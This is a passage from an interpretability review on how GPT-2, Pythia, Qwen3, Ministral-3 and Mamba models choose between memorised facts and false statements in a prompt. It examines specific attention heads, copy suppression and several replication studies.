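Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to the head's specialisation in geography, which is plausible. But the form of the prompt changed along with the subject matter. In the capitals task, the model could begin a new sentence and repeat the false statement from its first word. A COUNTERFACT prompt already begins the sentence, in slightly different words, so the model can't reach the false answer that way. Testing L15H7 on COUNTERFACT facts rewritten as questions would show how much of the failure comes from each change.

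### The template on thirty-one models

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the behavioural experiments, but not the head scaling, on 31 models. Seven are Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and four belong to the GPT-2 family. The newer ones are eleven Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with up to 32 billion parameters, and nine Ministral-3 models from the French company Mistral. For most of the newer models, they could compare a base version, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants or for reasoning.

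The facts come from ParaConflict, a 2025 benchmark whose creators used it to analyze attention heads. Fouilhé and colleagues expanded its capitals to 47,299 prompts about 218 countries and added five smaller sets, covering athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters, companies' founders, and official languages. They classified responses first by searching the first ten generated tokens for the stored answer or the one in the prompt, and then by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two complete answers. The two methods agreed closely on how often models recalled and less closely on how often they copied, mainly because a model sometimes wrote a third answer.

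Larger models still recalled more, on average. Across all 31 models, the rank correlation between size and recall was 0.48 for capitals, 0.43 for official languages, and between 0.77 and 0.81 for the other four relations. The stronger correlations are probably due in part to some models not having learned the facts. When the prompt contained no false statement, models above about one billion parameters correctly gave at least 85% of the capitals and official languages, but the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters never named the right author of a book. Their failure to recall authors under conflict therefore doesn't show whether they favor the prompt over a stored fact. Most models could name the capitals, and for capitals the correlation with size was weaker but still positive.

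In the Pythia family, the share of memorised answers rises with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest Pythia model Yu and colleagues tested in 2023, and then falls. Averaged across the published results for capitals, the share is about 3% at 160 million parameters, 39% at 1.4 billion and 64% at 2.8 billion. It drops to 34% at 6.9 billion and recovers only to 44% at 12 billion. Lost knowledge cannot explain the drop, because recall without a conflicting statement kept rising with size. The relationship looked more regular than it is because the 2023 study stopped at the model with the highest share.

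The makers of most newer models don't publish their training data, so Fouilhé and colleagues tested the effect of frequency using a general measure of how common a country's name is in web pages, Wikipedia and news. They counted a model as supporting the earlier finding if the rank correlation between this measure and recall was at least 0.3 and recall was at least five percentage points higher for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Of the 31 models, 17 met both conditions. The results cover only the queried country, so the claim about frequent cities remains untested on the newer models.

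| Model | Memorised answers, rarest tenth of countries | Memorised answers, most common tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.8% | 67.1% | 0.57 |
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

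Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the exceptions among the larger Qwen3 models. Qwen3 was trained on a reported 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so it may have learned even rare countries so well that frequency no longer matters. Or their measure of frequency may not match Qwen3's training data. A simpler explanation is possible for the post-trained Qwen3-14B: it gave the memorised capital on barely 1% of these prompts, so there was almost no recall for frequency to influence. Qwen3-Base-14B is better evidence that the effect can disappear, because it recalled the capital on more than a quarter of prompts, and no more often for common countries than for rare ones.

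Further training raised recall in some models and lowered it in others. On capitals, Qwen3's post-training lowered recall by 10 percentage points on average, while Ministral-3's instruction training raised it by 41. Ministral-3's reasoning versions recalled 14 points less than the base models. The effect could also reverse between models of different sizes. For book authors, post-training cut recall by 60 points in the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and raised it by 7 in the 14-billion one. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without the chat formatting that assistants normally receive, and allowed only ten tokens for an answer. This keeps the comparison uniform, but the figures don't describe how the post-trained models behave in ordinary use, especially those that reason at length before answering.

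### What the rest of the prompt does

The wording of the question changed the outcome more than any of these model properties did. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement and replaced the question with one of four unfinished sentences: "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" or "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-14B never favoured the memorised capital after the original question, but did so 95% of the time after "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The paper's abstract gives the largest swing as 80 points, but the body gives it as 95.

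Sensitivity to the question's wording was modest in the GPT-2 family, where the best and worst wordings differed by 7 to 16 points. In Pythia, the gap grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest. A model that never recalls a capital with one wording may therefore still have a strong stored answer, and rankings of models by their resistance to false context depend heavily on which question the researchers chose.

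Text between the false statement and the question also affects copying, even if it has nothing to do with capitals. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens on plant-cell biology, Pythia-2.8B's copying rate rose from 29% to 93%. In the two smallest Pythia models, longer filler reduced copying. True statements about other countries' capitals reduced copying at nearly every model size, as did an encyclopedia description of the queried country with the capital's name removed.

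The distance between the false statement and the question does not obviously explain the rise in copying in Pythia-2.8B. When the biology text came first and the false statement came right before the question, the copying rate was only 41%. Fouilhé and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which induction heads favour recent text. The effect also does not carry over reliably to other model families. The same biology text raised copying by 16 points in Qwen3-Base-4B but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the 3B Ministral-3 base model.

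Repetition had a more consistent effect, at least within Pythia. When the prompt stated the false capital twice instead of once, models of every size copied it between 85% and 97% of the time, and further repetitions added little.

Negated prompts give some idea of how literally the models copy. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the first sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London", which contradicts nothing the model has learned. Pythia-160M still preferred the stated city to the real capital ("London" to "Warsaw") on 97% of such prompts, about the same as without "not". Pythia-12B preferred the stated city on 51% of prompts without "not" and on 9% with it. The largest model seems to take some account of the sentence's meaning, while the smallest seems to copy a city just because it appears in the prompt.

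Only one of the changes tested moved all 31 models in the same direction. It replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage from ParaConflict, about 120 tokens long, that elaborates on the false claim. Each model's copying rate, averaged over all six relations, rose by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median rise of 19. The rise was smallest in GPT-2 models, which already copied on more than 90% of prompts, and largest in Qwen3-Base-8B, which went from 39% to 97%.

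With the passage in place, most of the differences between models disappeared. Every base model except Pythia-160M now copied at least 92% of the time. The instruction-trained Ministral-3 models copied least, at 71% to 76%. A coherent passage may increase copying because it gives reasons that a bare statement lacks. It may also name the false answer several times, and one extra repetition was enough to produce copying in Pythia. A control passage of the same length that states the false answer only once would help to separate these explanations.

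Fouilhé and colleagues also applied the logit lens to 500 prompts in each of several conditions. In all model families, the gap between the two answers became clear only in the second half of the layers. This fits the earlier evidence that attention brings the stored fact to the last position late in the computation. But the lens works poorly in early layers, so the result doesn't show that those layers play no part in the choice.

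### Copying in a model without attention

If copying depends on attention heads, a model without them should copy less. Mamba allows a test of this because it is a state-space model, which reads text from left to right and keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Its developers trained versions of it on the Pile, and these versions split text into tokens the same way Pythia does.

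In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) compared five pairs of Pythia and Mamba models of similar size, using 111 facts about capitals, currencies, chemical symbols, books, paintings and planets. They placed a false version of each fact, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", at the beginning, middle or end of a 9- or 31-line text of unrelated true statements, then asked the models for the fact. Both models in the smallest pair often failed to find answers in the text, so Sadi and colleagues do not interpret that comparison. The table gives the results for the other four pairs on the longer texts. Its last column shows how often Mamba could read a true answer from the text when it had not known the fact beforehand.

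| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeats the falsehood | Mamba repeats the falsehood | Mamba gives the true answer | Mamba reads an unknown fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 94.6% | 50.8% | 20.1% | 43 of 57 |
| 1B / 790M | 97.3% | 70.9% | 21.0% | 14 of 14 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 96.4% | 29.4% | 67.6% | 4 of 6 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95.5% | 76.3% | 21.6% | 7 of 8 |

Pythia repeated the falsehood more often in each of these pairs. Mamba could recall more of the facts, which could have explained the difference, but the difference remained when Sadi and colleagues looked only at facts that both models in a pair could recall. In the largest pair, Pythia repeated 264 of 279 falsehoods about such facts and Mamba repeated 210. The reading test shows that Mamba is not completely unable to find the line in the text. But the test provides the least evidence for the pair with the widest gap, because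 the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba had only six facts it could not recall and read four of them. Sadi and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might read a line reliably when it has no other answer and less reliably when a stored fact competes with it.

The kind of fact mattered more for Mamba than for Pythia. Over the four pairs, Mamba repeated 67% of the falsehoods about capitals and planets but only 35% of those about authors and 37% of those about chemical symbols. Sadi and colleagues point out that a title and its author, or an element and its symbol, are closely linked in ordinary text. This is consistent with the results for Pythia and the Wikipedia-trained model, where frequent pairs were harder to override.

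Sadi and colleagues describe the attention models as deferring to the context almost unconditionally. This conclusion is too strong, because their prompt instructs the model to answer using only the text, gives two worked examples with invented facts, and asks for the answer "according to the text". Repeating the falsehood is therefore the correct response. Pythia-1.4B repeated it on 97% of all the conflict items here. The same model gave the false city on only 26% of the prompts in the 2023 study, which contained no such instruction, so attention does not make copying automatic even in this model.

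Copying does not require attention either. With the short texts, Mamba-2.8B repeated the falsehood 93.7% of the time, and in a pilot with easier facts it did so on all 72 items, the same as Pythia-2.8B. The advantage of attention appears mainly as the task gets harder. When the text grew from 9 to 31 lines, Pythia-2.8B lost only about four points, while Mamba-2.8B lost seventeen. But the gap did not change steadily with model size, and the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba copied far less than the smaller 790-million one. Differences in training settings or other parts of the models could contribute to this irregularity.

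One such part is the gate that controls how quickly a state-space model's memory of earlier tokens fades. In *On the Importance of Gating*, Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) argue that strong gating makes these models tend to memorise during training, even when their memory is large enough to use the context. They analyse a simplified task in which the model sees a list of labelled items and must then give the label of one of them. Each item usually has the same label, but with probability ε the list shows the opposite one. A model that memorises the usual labels will therefore be right most of the time, but it has to read the list to be right every time.

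Let *d* be the fraction of an item's signal that survives until the question. Strong gating or a long distance makes *d* small. At the start of training, the model's tendency to read the list grows faster than its tendency to memorise by a factor of

P·d² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + d)²)

where P is the number of different items. With 100 items and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 14 if half the signal survives, so reading develops first. If only a twentieth survives, the factor is about 0.3 and memorising develops first. The model can still learn to read the list later, but the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to 1/(d·log(1/d)), which can be extremely long for distant items.

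Tong and colleagues also tested the idea on pretrained Mamba models, which they trained further to choose among software tools described in the prompt. Changing the gate before this training could raise or lower the models' hallucination rate, and a weaker gate than the original sometimes improved performance. Mamba's preference for its own answers could therefore come partly from how its memory fades and not from the absence of attention as such. The effect of the false line's position only partly fits this explanation. Averaged over the four pairs, Mamba repeated the falsehood 64% of the time when it came last, as expected if its memory fades. But it repeated 60% of falsehoods at the start of the text and only 47% of those in the middle, although those at the start had the longest time to fade.

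## GPT-2 and Pythia on ten thousand "Redefine" prompts

The effect of reversing L15H7 did not carry over from capitals to COUNTERFACT. Ortu and colleagues took all their prompts from COUNTERFACT, so a head that stands out in their averages must matter for a large share of prompts about languages, places, organisations and people.

Ortu and colleagues worked mainly on GPT-2 small, because most earlier work of this kind used it. In an appendix they repeated the analysis on Pythia-6.9B, which has about sixty times as many parameters and 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Each model received its own set of 10,000 "Redefine" prompts. GPT-2 small gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on 96% of them, and Pythia did so on about 70%. To find where this preference arises, they first compared layers and token positions, then the attention and MLP blocks, and finally the individual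 heads.

### Where each answer is readable

At every layer and position, they projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary and recorded the logits of the two candidate answers. In the early layers of GPT-2, the true answer ("Apple" in the running example) had its highest logit at the subject. Much of this came from the first MLP block, which on average raised that logit from 0.38 to 0.74 at the first mention of the subject and from 0.9 to 1.93 at the second.

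This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which early MLP layers add related attributes to the subject's vector. But the numbers are small compared with the final logits of about 15, and some subjects' names contain the answer, which could produce the same reading without any recall.

In the early layers, the counterfactual token had its highest logit at the attribute position. This is expected, because the vector there begins as the embedding of "Google", and GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. How long the token stays readable is more informative. At its own position, it was among the 20 highest-scoring tokens during the first five layers and ranked between 20th and 70th in the last part of the network. Some fading is natural, since the model's task at that position is to predict what follows "Google", but the token was still near the top of a vocabulary of about 50,000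 in the layers where other heads copy it.

Dotsinski and colleagues repeated these measurements and report that, for Pythia-6.9B, neither their results nor the original ones support the claim about the subject position at any layer. The logits at the subject were notably lower than at the other positions they plotted. The factual token scored highest on the words of the first "was developed by", including the "by" just before the false answer.

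Dotsinski and colleagues describe these as the positions that most strongly influence the factual prediction, but a logit reading can't establish influence. At the first "by", the model has processed only "Redefine: iPhone was developed by". Nothing has contradicted the stored fact yet, and "Apple" is the natural next word, so a high logit for it there is just the model's prediction at that point in the text. Testing whether any of this information reaches the end of the prompt would require blocking the last position from attending to the first "by", or patching the vector there. The weak reading at the subject also doesn't rule out that Pythia stores the fact there.

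At the last position of the prompt, where GPT-2 makes its prediction, the logits of both answers rose with every layer, from below 1 at the start to around 15 at the end. The false answer's logit began to exceed the true answer's after the fifth layer, and the gap then widened. Dotsinski and colleagues found that roughly the first 17 of Pythia's 32 layers had little effect on either logit.

Logits can all rise together without changing any probability. In *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025) therefore also measured GPT-2's answers after passing the logits through the softmax, which makes each answer's score depend on the scores of all the other words. They confirmed that a subset of specialised attention heads drives the competition and that it emerges mainly in the later layers, so the late timing is unlikely to be a side effect of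 measuring raw logits.

### Attention blocks and MLP blocks

Ortu and colleagues next computed each block's margin at the last position. In GPT-2, the margins of both the attention and MLP blocks were close to zero in layers 0 to 4. In later layers they grew, slowly for the MLP blocks and faster for the attention blocks, whose margins also varied much more. The attention margin was almost always larger than the MLP margin. The last attention block instead had a negative margin of about −0.8, which favours the fact.

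From these results they conclude that attention blocks write most of the factual and counterfactual information to the last position. The margins support only the narrower claim that attention accounts for most of the *difference* between the two answers. Suppose an MLP block adds 4 to the logits of all technology companies after "was developed by". Its margin is zero, even though it has raised both "Google" and "Apple" above thousands of other words. To find how much of the two logits' rise to 15 comes from attention, one would need to measure each block's effect on each logit separately.

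The early layers may contribute to copying even though their margins are near zero, because the first of the two heads behind induction works at the attribute position, where this measurement doesn't detect it.

Pythia-6.9B differs in that its MLP blocks contribute more to the factual token's logit in the final layers, according to the appendix. This resembles Lv, Chen and Zhang's account of recall, in which deep MLP blocks help produce the answer after attention has delivered the subject. The general result still holds, since Dotsinski and colleagues found that attention blocks contribute more than MLP blocks to the competition in both models.

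### Heads that read the false answer and lower it

A few of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads produce most of the difference. L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 strongly favour copying. L9H6 and L9H9 together account for 65% of the margin in layer 9, and L7H2 and L7H10 together account for 75% of the large positive contribution in layer 7.

Only two heads strongly favour the fact. L10H7 contributes 33% of the sum of all negative margins in the network, and L11H10 contributes 37%. This sum covers everything that works against copying, and other components outweigh it on most prompts.

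The results for individual heads also explain the −0.8 in the last attention block, because L11H10 is in that block and lowers "Google". Ortu and colleagues first suggest a different reason, that the last layers may be moving factual information to the end of the prompt, as Geva and colleagues had described. One layer earlier, L10H7 also lowers "Google", but L10H0 and L10H10 in the same block raise it. These opposing contributions partly cancel, so the block's total doesn't show how large they are.

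The copying heads attend to "Google", which they must do to copy it. L10H7 and L11H10, which favour "Apple", also attend mainly to "Google". This was surprising, because one would expect them to attend to "iPhone", extract the developer's name and add it at the last position. The attention patterns of the two groups look so similar that one could not tell the groups apart by where they attend.

The copying heads raise the logit of "Google", while L10H7 and L11H10 lower it (by 1.13 and 1.05 on average) without raising the logit of "Apple".

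Ortu and colleagues suggest that lowering the false answer may be easier for a model to learn than raising the true one. This is plausible because a head that raises "Apple" needs a mapping from "iPhone" to its developer, and other facts need other mappings. To lower "Google", a head only has to read the word in the prompt and write something close to its negative, and one set of weights can do that for many different words. However, such a head has no obvious need to detect whether the statement is false. Earlier work had found that both heads suppress copying in GPT-2 small, meaning that they lower the logit of a token the model is about to repeat from the prompt.

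Lowering the score of "Google" makes the model answer "Apple" only if "Apple" has the next highest score. The components that raise "Apple" close to the top therefore matter too, even if their margins are small because they raise both names. Ortu and colleagues conclude that most of the contribution to the factual prediction comes from suppressing the false answer. A safer conclusion is that suppression often determines which of two answers the model gives when other parts of the model have already made both likely.

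In Pythia-6.9B, Ortu and colleagues identify L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 as the heads that favour the fact. Like the heads that favour copying, they attend mainly to the false answer. Pythia and GPT-2 differ in size, architecture and training text, so this pattern is unlikely to be specific to GPT-2.

### Removing the two heads and strengthening them

Margins describe what a head adds directly, so Ortu and colleagues also tested how changing the heads affected the model's answers. When they removed L10H7 and L11H10 together, the share of factual answers in GPT-2 small fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. The absolute change is small because the model rarely gave the fact to begin with, but about five out of six factual answers depended on these two heads.

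They then strengthened the heads by multiplying by α = 5 each head's attention value from the last position to the attribute position. In GPT-2, factual answers rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia, the same change in three heads raised them from 30% to about 50%.

Ortu and colleagues stress that they altered only two of the 33,264 attention values GPT-2 small computes for a 21-token prompt. This comparison is impressive but a little misleading, since most of those values don't directly affect the last position. It is fairer to compare the two altered values with those of the model's 142 other heads at the same position.

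Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, ran the experiment again with more attention to what happens as α grows. For GPT-2 small they counted factual answers among the 10,000 prompts at six values:

| α applied to L10H7 and L11H10 | Factual answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (no attention to the false answer) | 65 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
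| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

The first two rows match the earlier figures almost exactly, since 4.13% of 10,000 is 413 and 0.65% is 65. At zero, Campregher and colleagues switched off only the attention from the last position to the false answer. Ortu and colleagues either removed the same two values when they "ablated" the heads, or removed the heads altogether and the rest of the heads' output made no difference. In both cases, these heads affect the outcome almost entirely by attending to the false answer.

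The best value for GPT-2 was 10, although Ortu and colleagues had reported 5. The two counts differ by only 242 prompts, which Campregher and colleagues do not consider critical.

The last row matters more, because at α = 100 the model gives the fact about as rarely as at α = 0. At α = 0, the two heads don't attend to the false answer, so they no longer suppress "Google" and the model copies it. At α = 100, they attend to it a hundred times more than normal, and the model mostly gives neither answer. A head's output is a vector that affects every token's logit to some degree, so the small amounts it adds to unrelated words also grow a hundredfold, and some of those words probably end up with higher logits than "Apple". In Pythia, the frequency of the fact also rose and then fell as α increased.

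A change this drastic might disrupt copying no matter which heads are modified. To check, Campregher and colleagues modified other, randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2, using four random seeds. Up to α = 10, the model mostly kept giving the false answer. Above that, it sometimes produced words that were neither the false answer nor the factual one. So the rise in factual answers at moderate strength depends on which heads are modified, while the breakdown at very high strength is a more general effect.

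The control is still incomplete because a randomly chosen head may pay hardly any attention to the attribute position, and multiplying a tiny attention value by 5 changes very little. A stricter test would boost heads that attend to the false answer as much as L10H7 and L11H10 do. But many such heads in GPT-2 favour copying, so boosting them should make "Google" more likely, and the comparison would mainly confirm that the sign of a head's output matters.

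Both models stopped at about 50%. GPT-2 may have stopped there because it hasn't stored many of the answers. Dotsinski and colleagues found that it completes only 5,179 of its 10,000 statements correctly even without the false sentence, although the selection was supposed to exclude statements it gets wrong. Missing knowledge can't explain the limit in Pythia, which completes 9,137 of its own 10,000 correctly. Stored knowledge also doesn't account for all of GPT-2's improvement, since Campregher and colleagues show that most of its boosted factual answers come on prompts whose subject already contains the answer.

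The intervention also requires someone to identify the false word. The factor α applies to the attention paid to one position, which Ortu and colleagues know because they built the prompts. A user who already knew which word was wrong could delete it. The experiment convincingly shows that a few heads can change the outcome, but it is not yet a way to make a model more truthful.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had much less success when they scaled up L15H7 to increase recall. They also found more heads that favour the memorised answer, some of them in earlier layers. Ortu and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference. Their own prompts cover more topics, which may have led them to fewer, more specialised heads. The two sets of prompts are also worded differently, and changing the attention values is more focused than scaling a whole head.

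The heads' different roles may be a further reason. L15H7 appears to carry geographical information, while L10H7 and L11H10 mainly suppress the word in the prompt. When copying has a large lead, weakening the copied answer may work better than strengthening the fact. The starting points also differ. GPT-2 gave the fact on 4% of prompts, which left far more room for improvement than the 43% in the capitals task. Pythia-6.9B started at 30% and gained about 20 points.

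Neither team had a strict rule for choosing heads. Dotsinski and colleagues call Ortu's choice of heads, their number and the scaling factor somewhat arbitrary, since it rests largely on inspecting the margins by eye. Wiegman and colleagues tried other combinations in GPT-2 and report that boosting several of the heads that favour the fact together can increase factual answers by more than the separate gains would suggest. Suppressing the copying heads at the same time increased the gain further.

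Such synergy doesn't require the heads to interact. Suppose "Google" leads "Apple" by 6 logits on a prompt, and boosting either of two heads cuts that lead by 4. Boosting one head leaves "Google" ahead by 2, while boosting both puts "Apple" ahead by 2. The effects on the logits add up, but the count of factual answers changes only when both heads are boosted. Weakening a copying head also reduces the lead, by lowering the logit for "Google", and can flip more prompts in the same way. Showing a real interaction would require evidence that the joint effect on the *logits* differs from the sum of the separate effects.

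Wiegman and colleagues also propose describing the two heads as copy regulators, which reduce copying when the statement in the prompt is false and increase it when the statement is true. If this is right, the heads are sensitive to truth in some way, and "factual" is a fair label for them. Campregher and colleagues disagree, because they found that strengthening the same heads can also suppress correct answers that appear in the prompt.

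The three replications agree more on the basic results than on what the heads do. All three found that the competition happens mainly in attention and that a few heads have an outsized effect on it. They are not entirely independent, since the three teams share a co-author, Maria Heuss of the University of Amsterdam, and Campregher's and Dotsinski's teams started from the original code and prompts. But Dotsinski's team corrected errors in the code and rebuilt the datasets, keeping only facts that each model could complete without the false statement. The findings about blocks and heads also held on the resulting 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 and 10,697 for Pythia.

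### When the two answers are similar words

Results differ widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. Ortu and colleagues suspected that the choice of false answer mattered, so they measured how similar each false answer was to the true one. They used Word2Vec, a model from 2013 that gives each word a vector of 300 numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Words that occur in similar contexts, as "Google" and "Apple" presumably do, have vectors that point in similar directions, and so have a high cosine similarity. They sorted the prompts by this similarity, divided them into ten groups of 1,000, and counted the factual answers in each group for models of several sizes.

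In all the models, factual answers became more common as the two words became more similar. In Pythia-6.9B, the largest, their share reached almost 45% "when the token similarity reaches 90%", compared with 30% over the whole dataset. The 90% probably refers to a prompt's place in the ranking, not to a cosine similarity of 0.9, since the groups are tenths of the dataset. Larger models also gave more factual answers than smaller ones when the similarity was low.

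Ortu and colleagues say that similar tokens confuse the model. The way logits are computed may explain this. If "Google" and "Apple" have similar vectors in the unembedding matrix, a head that raises the logit of one will also raise the logit of the other. For example, if copying adds 10 to the logit of "Google" and the overlap between the two vectors is 0.2, it also adds 2 to "Apple", so "Google" leads by 8. With an overlap of 0.8, it adds 8 to "Apple", and "Google" leads by only 2.

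Recall has the same problem in reverse, because raising the score of "Apple" now also raises that of "Google". Both mechanisms therefore have less effect on the gap between the two scores, and smaller influences, such as a general bias towards one of the words, decide more of the outcomes. In a model that usually copies, this should bring the share of factual answers closer to a half, which matches the direction of the observed change. The explanation assumes that words similar in Word2Vec are also similar in the unembedding matrices of GPT-2 and Pythia. This is generally likely, but Ortu and colleagues did not measure it.

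Similarity may not explain the differences between the ten groups, because the groups also contain different facts. If pairs of languages tend to be more similar than pairs of cities or companies, for example, the most similar group will contain many prompts about languages, and the models may recall those facts more reliably or by a different mechanism. The subjects in that group could also be more familiar, and facts about familiar subjects were harder to override in the capitals experiments. To isolate the effect of similarity, one could keep the subject and the true answer fixed and change only the false answer, comparing "iPhone was developed by Google" with "iPhone was developed by Nestlé". COUNTERFACT records with the same relation could easily supply other false answers.

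Ortu and colleagues connect their result on model size to earlier findings that larger models store and retrieve more facts, which can then compete with the prompt. They did not expect the trend to continue indefinitely, and their limitations section raises the possibility of a U-shaped curve, in which copying becomes less dominant as models grow and then more dominant again beyond some size. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller later found a reversal of this kind, at least for capitals, with recall dropping in Pythia models above 2.8 billion parameters.

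## What attention head L10H7 does: suppressing falsehoods or suppressing repetition

L10H7 and L11H10 lower "Google" on the "Redefine" prompt, and boosting them makes GPT-2 small give the factual answer about half the time. Campregher and colleagues set out two possible explanations. The heads might lower tokens that the model represents as false, which would require some access to its stored facts about iPhones. Or they might lower any token the model is about to repeat from the prompt, and "Google" happens to be both repeated and false.

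The "Redefine" prompts can't separate these hypotheses because the word that the model is likely to copy is always the wrong answer. A prompt with a true statement can, such as "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the head suppresses falsehoods, it has nothing to suppress here, so boosting it should change little. If it suppresses repetition, it should suppress "Apple", and boosting it should make the correct answer *less* common. This matters in practice because boosting a head that suppresses repetition would make a model worse at taking answers from an accurate document.

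### From "love" to "war"

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies L10H7 on ordinary web text instead of prompts about facts. Its main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Components in earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the prompt. At the last position, L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", leaving "war" as the top prediction. Removing the head makes the model write "love and love", according to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing about the paper.

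This mechanism is called copy suppression. None of its steps depends on whether a statement is true. On a "Redefine" prompt, the same steps would lower the probability of "Google" because induction heads have already made "Google" likely.

To measure how much of L10H7's effect is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its total benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before L10H7, was one of the two words the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens the head lowered most. In the sample, 80% of cases met all three conditions. In one case the text read "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", and the head made a second "Adobe" less likely and the correct next word, "passwords", more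 likely.

### Reading the rule from the weights

McDougall and colleagues made two calculations from the head's weights, one for each half of its function. The weights show what the head would do with any token, not only what it does on particular texts.

For the output, they imagined L10H7 attending to a single token and computed what it would add to the logit of every token in the vocabulary:

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

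W_E contains each token's embedding. MLP₀ is the first MLP block, and GPT-2 small uses its output more than the raw embedding to identify tokens. W_OV is the head's value matrix combined with its output matrix, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The resulting matrix has a row and a column for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens. The column for "love" lists the head's effect on every logit when it attends to "love", so the diagonal entries give the effect of attending to each token on that token's own logit.

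For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column, which means that when the head attends to a token such as "love", that token is usually one of the ten it lowers most. Most of the clearest exceptions were function words such as "of", "that" and "their". In real text, too, when L10H7 placed more than 10% of its attention on a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed tokens 78.24% of the time.

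The head often suppresses related forms of a word even more than the word itself. After "prisons" it may suppress "prison" most, and after "Wrap" it may suppress "wrapping" most. In 42% of the cases from real text, the word it attended to was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the top one. In 90% of those cases, the top one was a related form of the word.

The other calculation measures which words the head attends to. An attention head compares a query from the position receiving information with a key from each position it could attend to. McDougall and colleagues used one token's unembedding vector as the query, to simulate a residual stream that predicts that token, and another token's MLP₀ output as the key, to simulate a word in the prompt. Scoring every pair gives another 50,000-by-50,000 table. In 95.72% of its rows, the largest score was on the diagonal, where both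 tokens are the same. A stream that predicts "love" therefore makes the head attend more to "love" than to any other word.

A head that merely attends to another copy of the current word could also produce this result, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. McDougall and colleagues checked this by using the representation of a word in the text for both the query and the key. The diagonal stood out much less, so the head seems to match predicted words with earlier words. Copy suppression requires this matching on the "Redefine" prompt, where the current word is "by" and the predicted word is "Google".

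Interventions support the view that L10H7 suppresses repetition. In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After John and Mary reached the shop, Mary handed some milk to". The correct word is "John", and three attention heads, called name movers, copy it to the end of the sentence. L10H7 and L11H10 attend to "John" and lower its score, even though it is correct. When McDougall and colleagues replaced what these two heads received from the name movers with values from other prompts, the heads no longer attended much more to "John" than to "Mary". The remaining difference in attention was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

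L9H6 and L9H9 contributed most to L10H7's preference for "John". Ortu and colleagues found that the same two heads strongly favour "Google" on the "Redefine" prompts. Copying and suppression are therefore probably not independent on these prompts, because L10H7 should suppress more strongly when the layer-9 heads copy more strongly.

### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues next removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. Of the output they kept, they used only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. For "All's fair in love and", this keeps the head's reduction of the logit for "love" and removes almost everything else.

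They compared the model's predictions before and after with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if the two are identical. The share of the head's effect that survives is

1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed)

where each D is the average divergence from the unmodified model, and "removed" means that an average replaces the head's direct contribution to the logits. The result was 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, it was 88.1%.

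This is a very thorough account of one head, but the same filters that preserved 76.9% of L10H7's effect also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. A head that does something quite different would therefore not score zero. The figure also depends on the measure. The filtered head keeps 82% of L10H7's average improvement to the model's predictions, but scores only 45% on how closely it matches the size of the change on each separate prediction. The average hides a lot of variation, because L10H7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better.

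The researchers also can't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. In the 76.9% test, they kept the head's actual attention weights for the tokens they retained, so they didn't have to predict those weights. When they computed attention only from how strongly the stream pointed towards each token in the prompt, they recovered 25% of the effect. Including related word forms and fitting two numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. *All's Fair in Love and Love* describes the researchers' poor understanding of the head's query as the project's main limitation.

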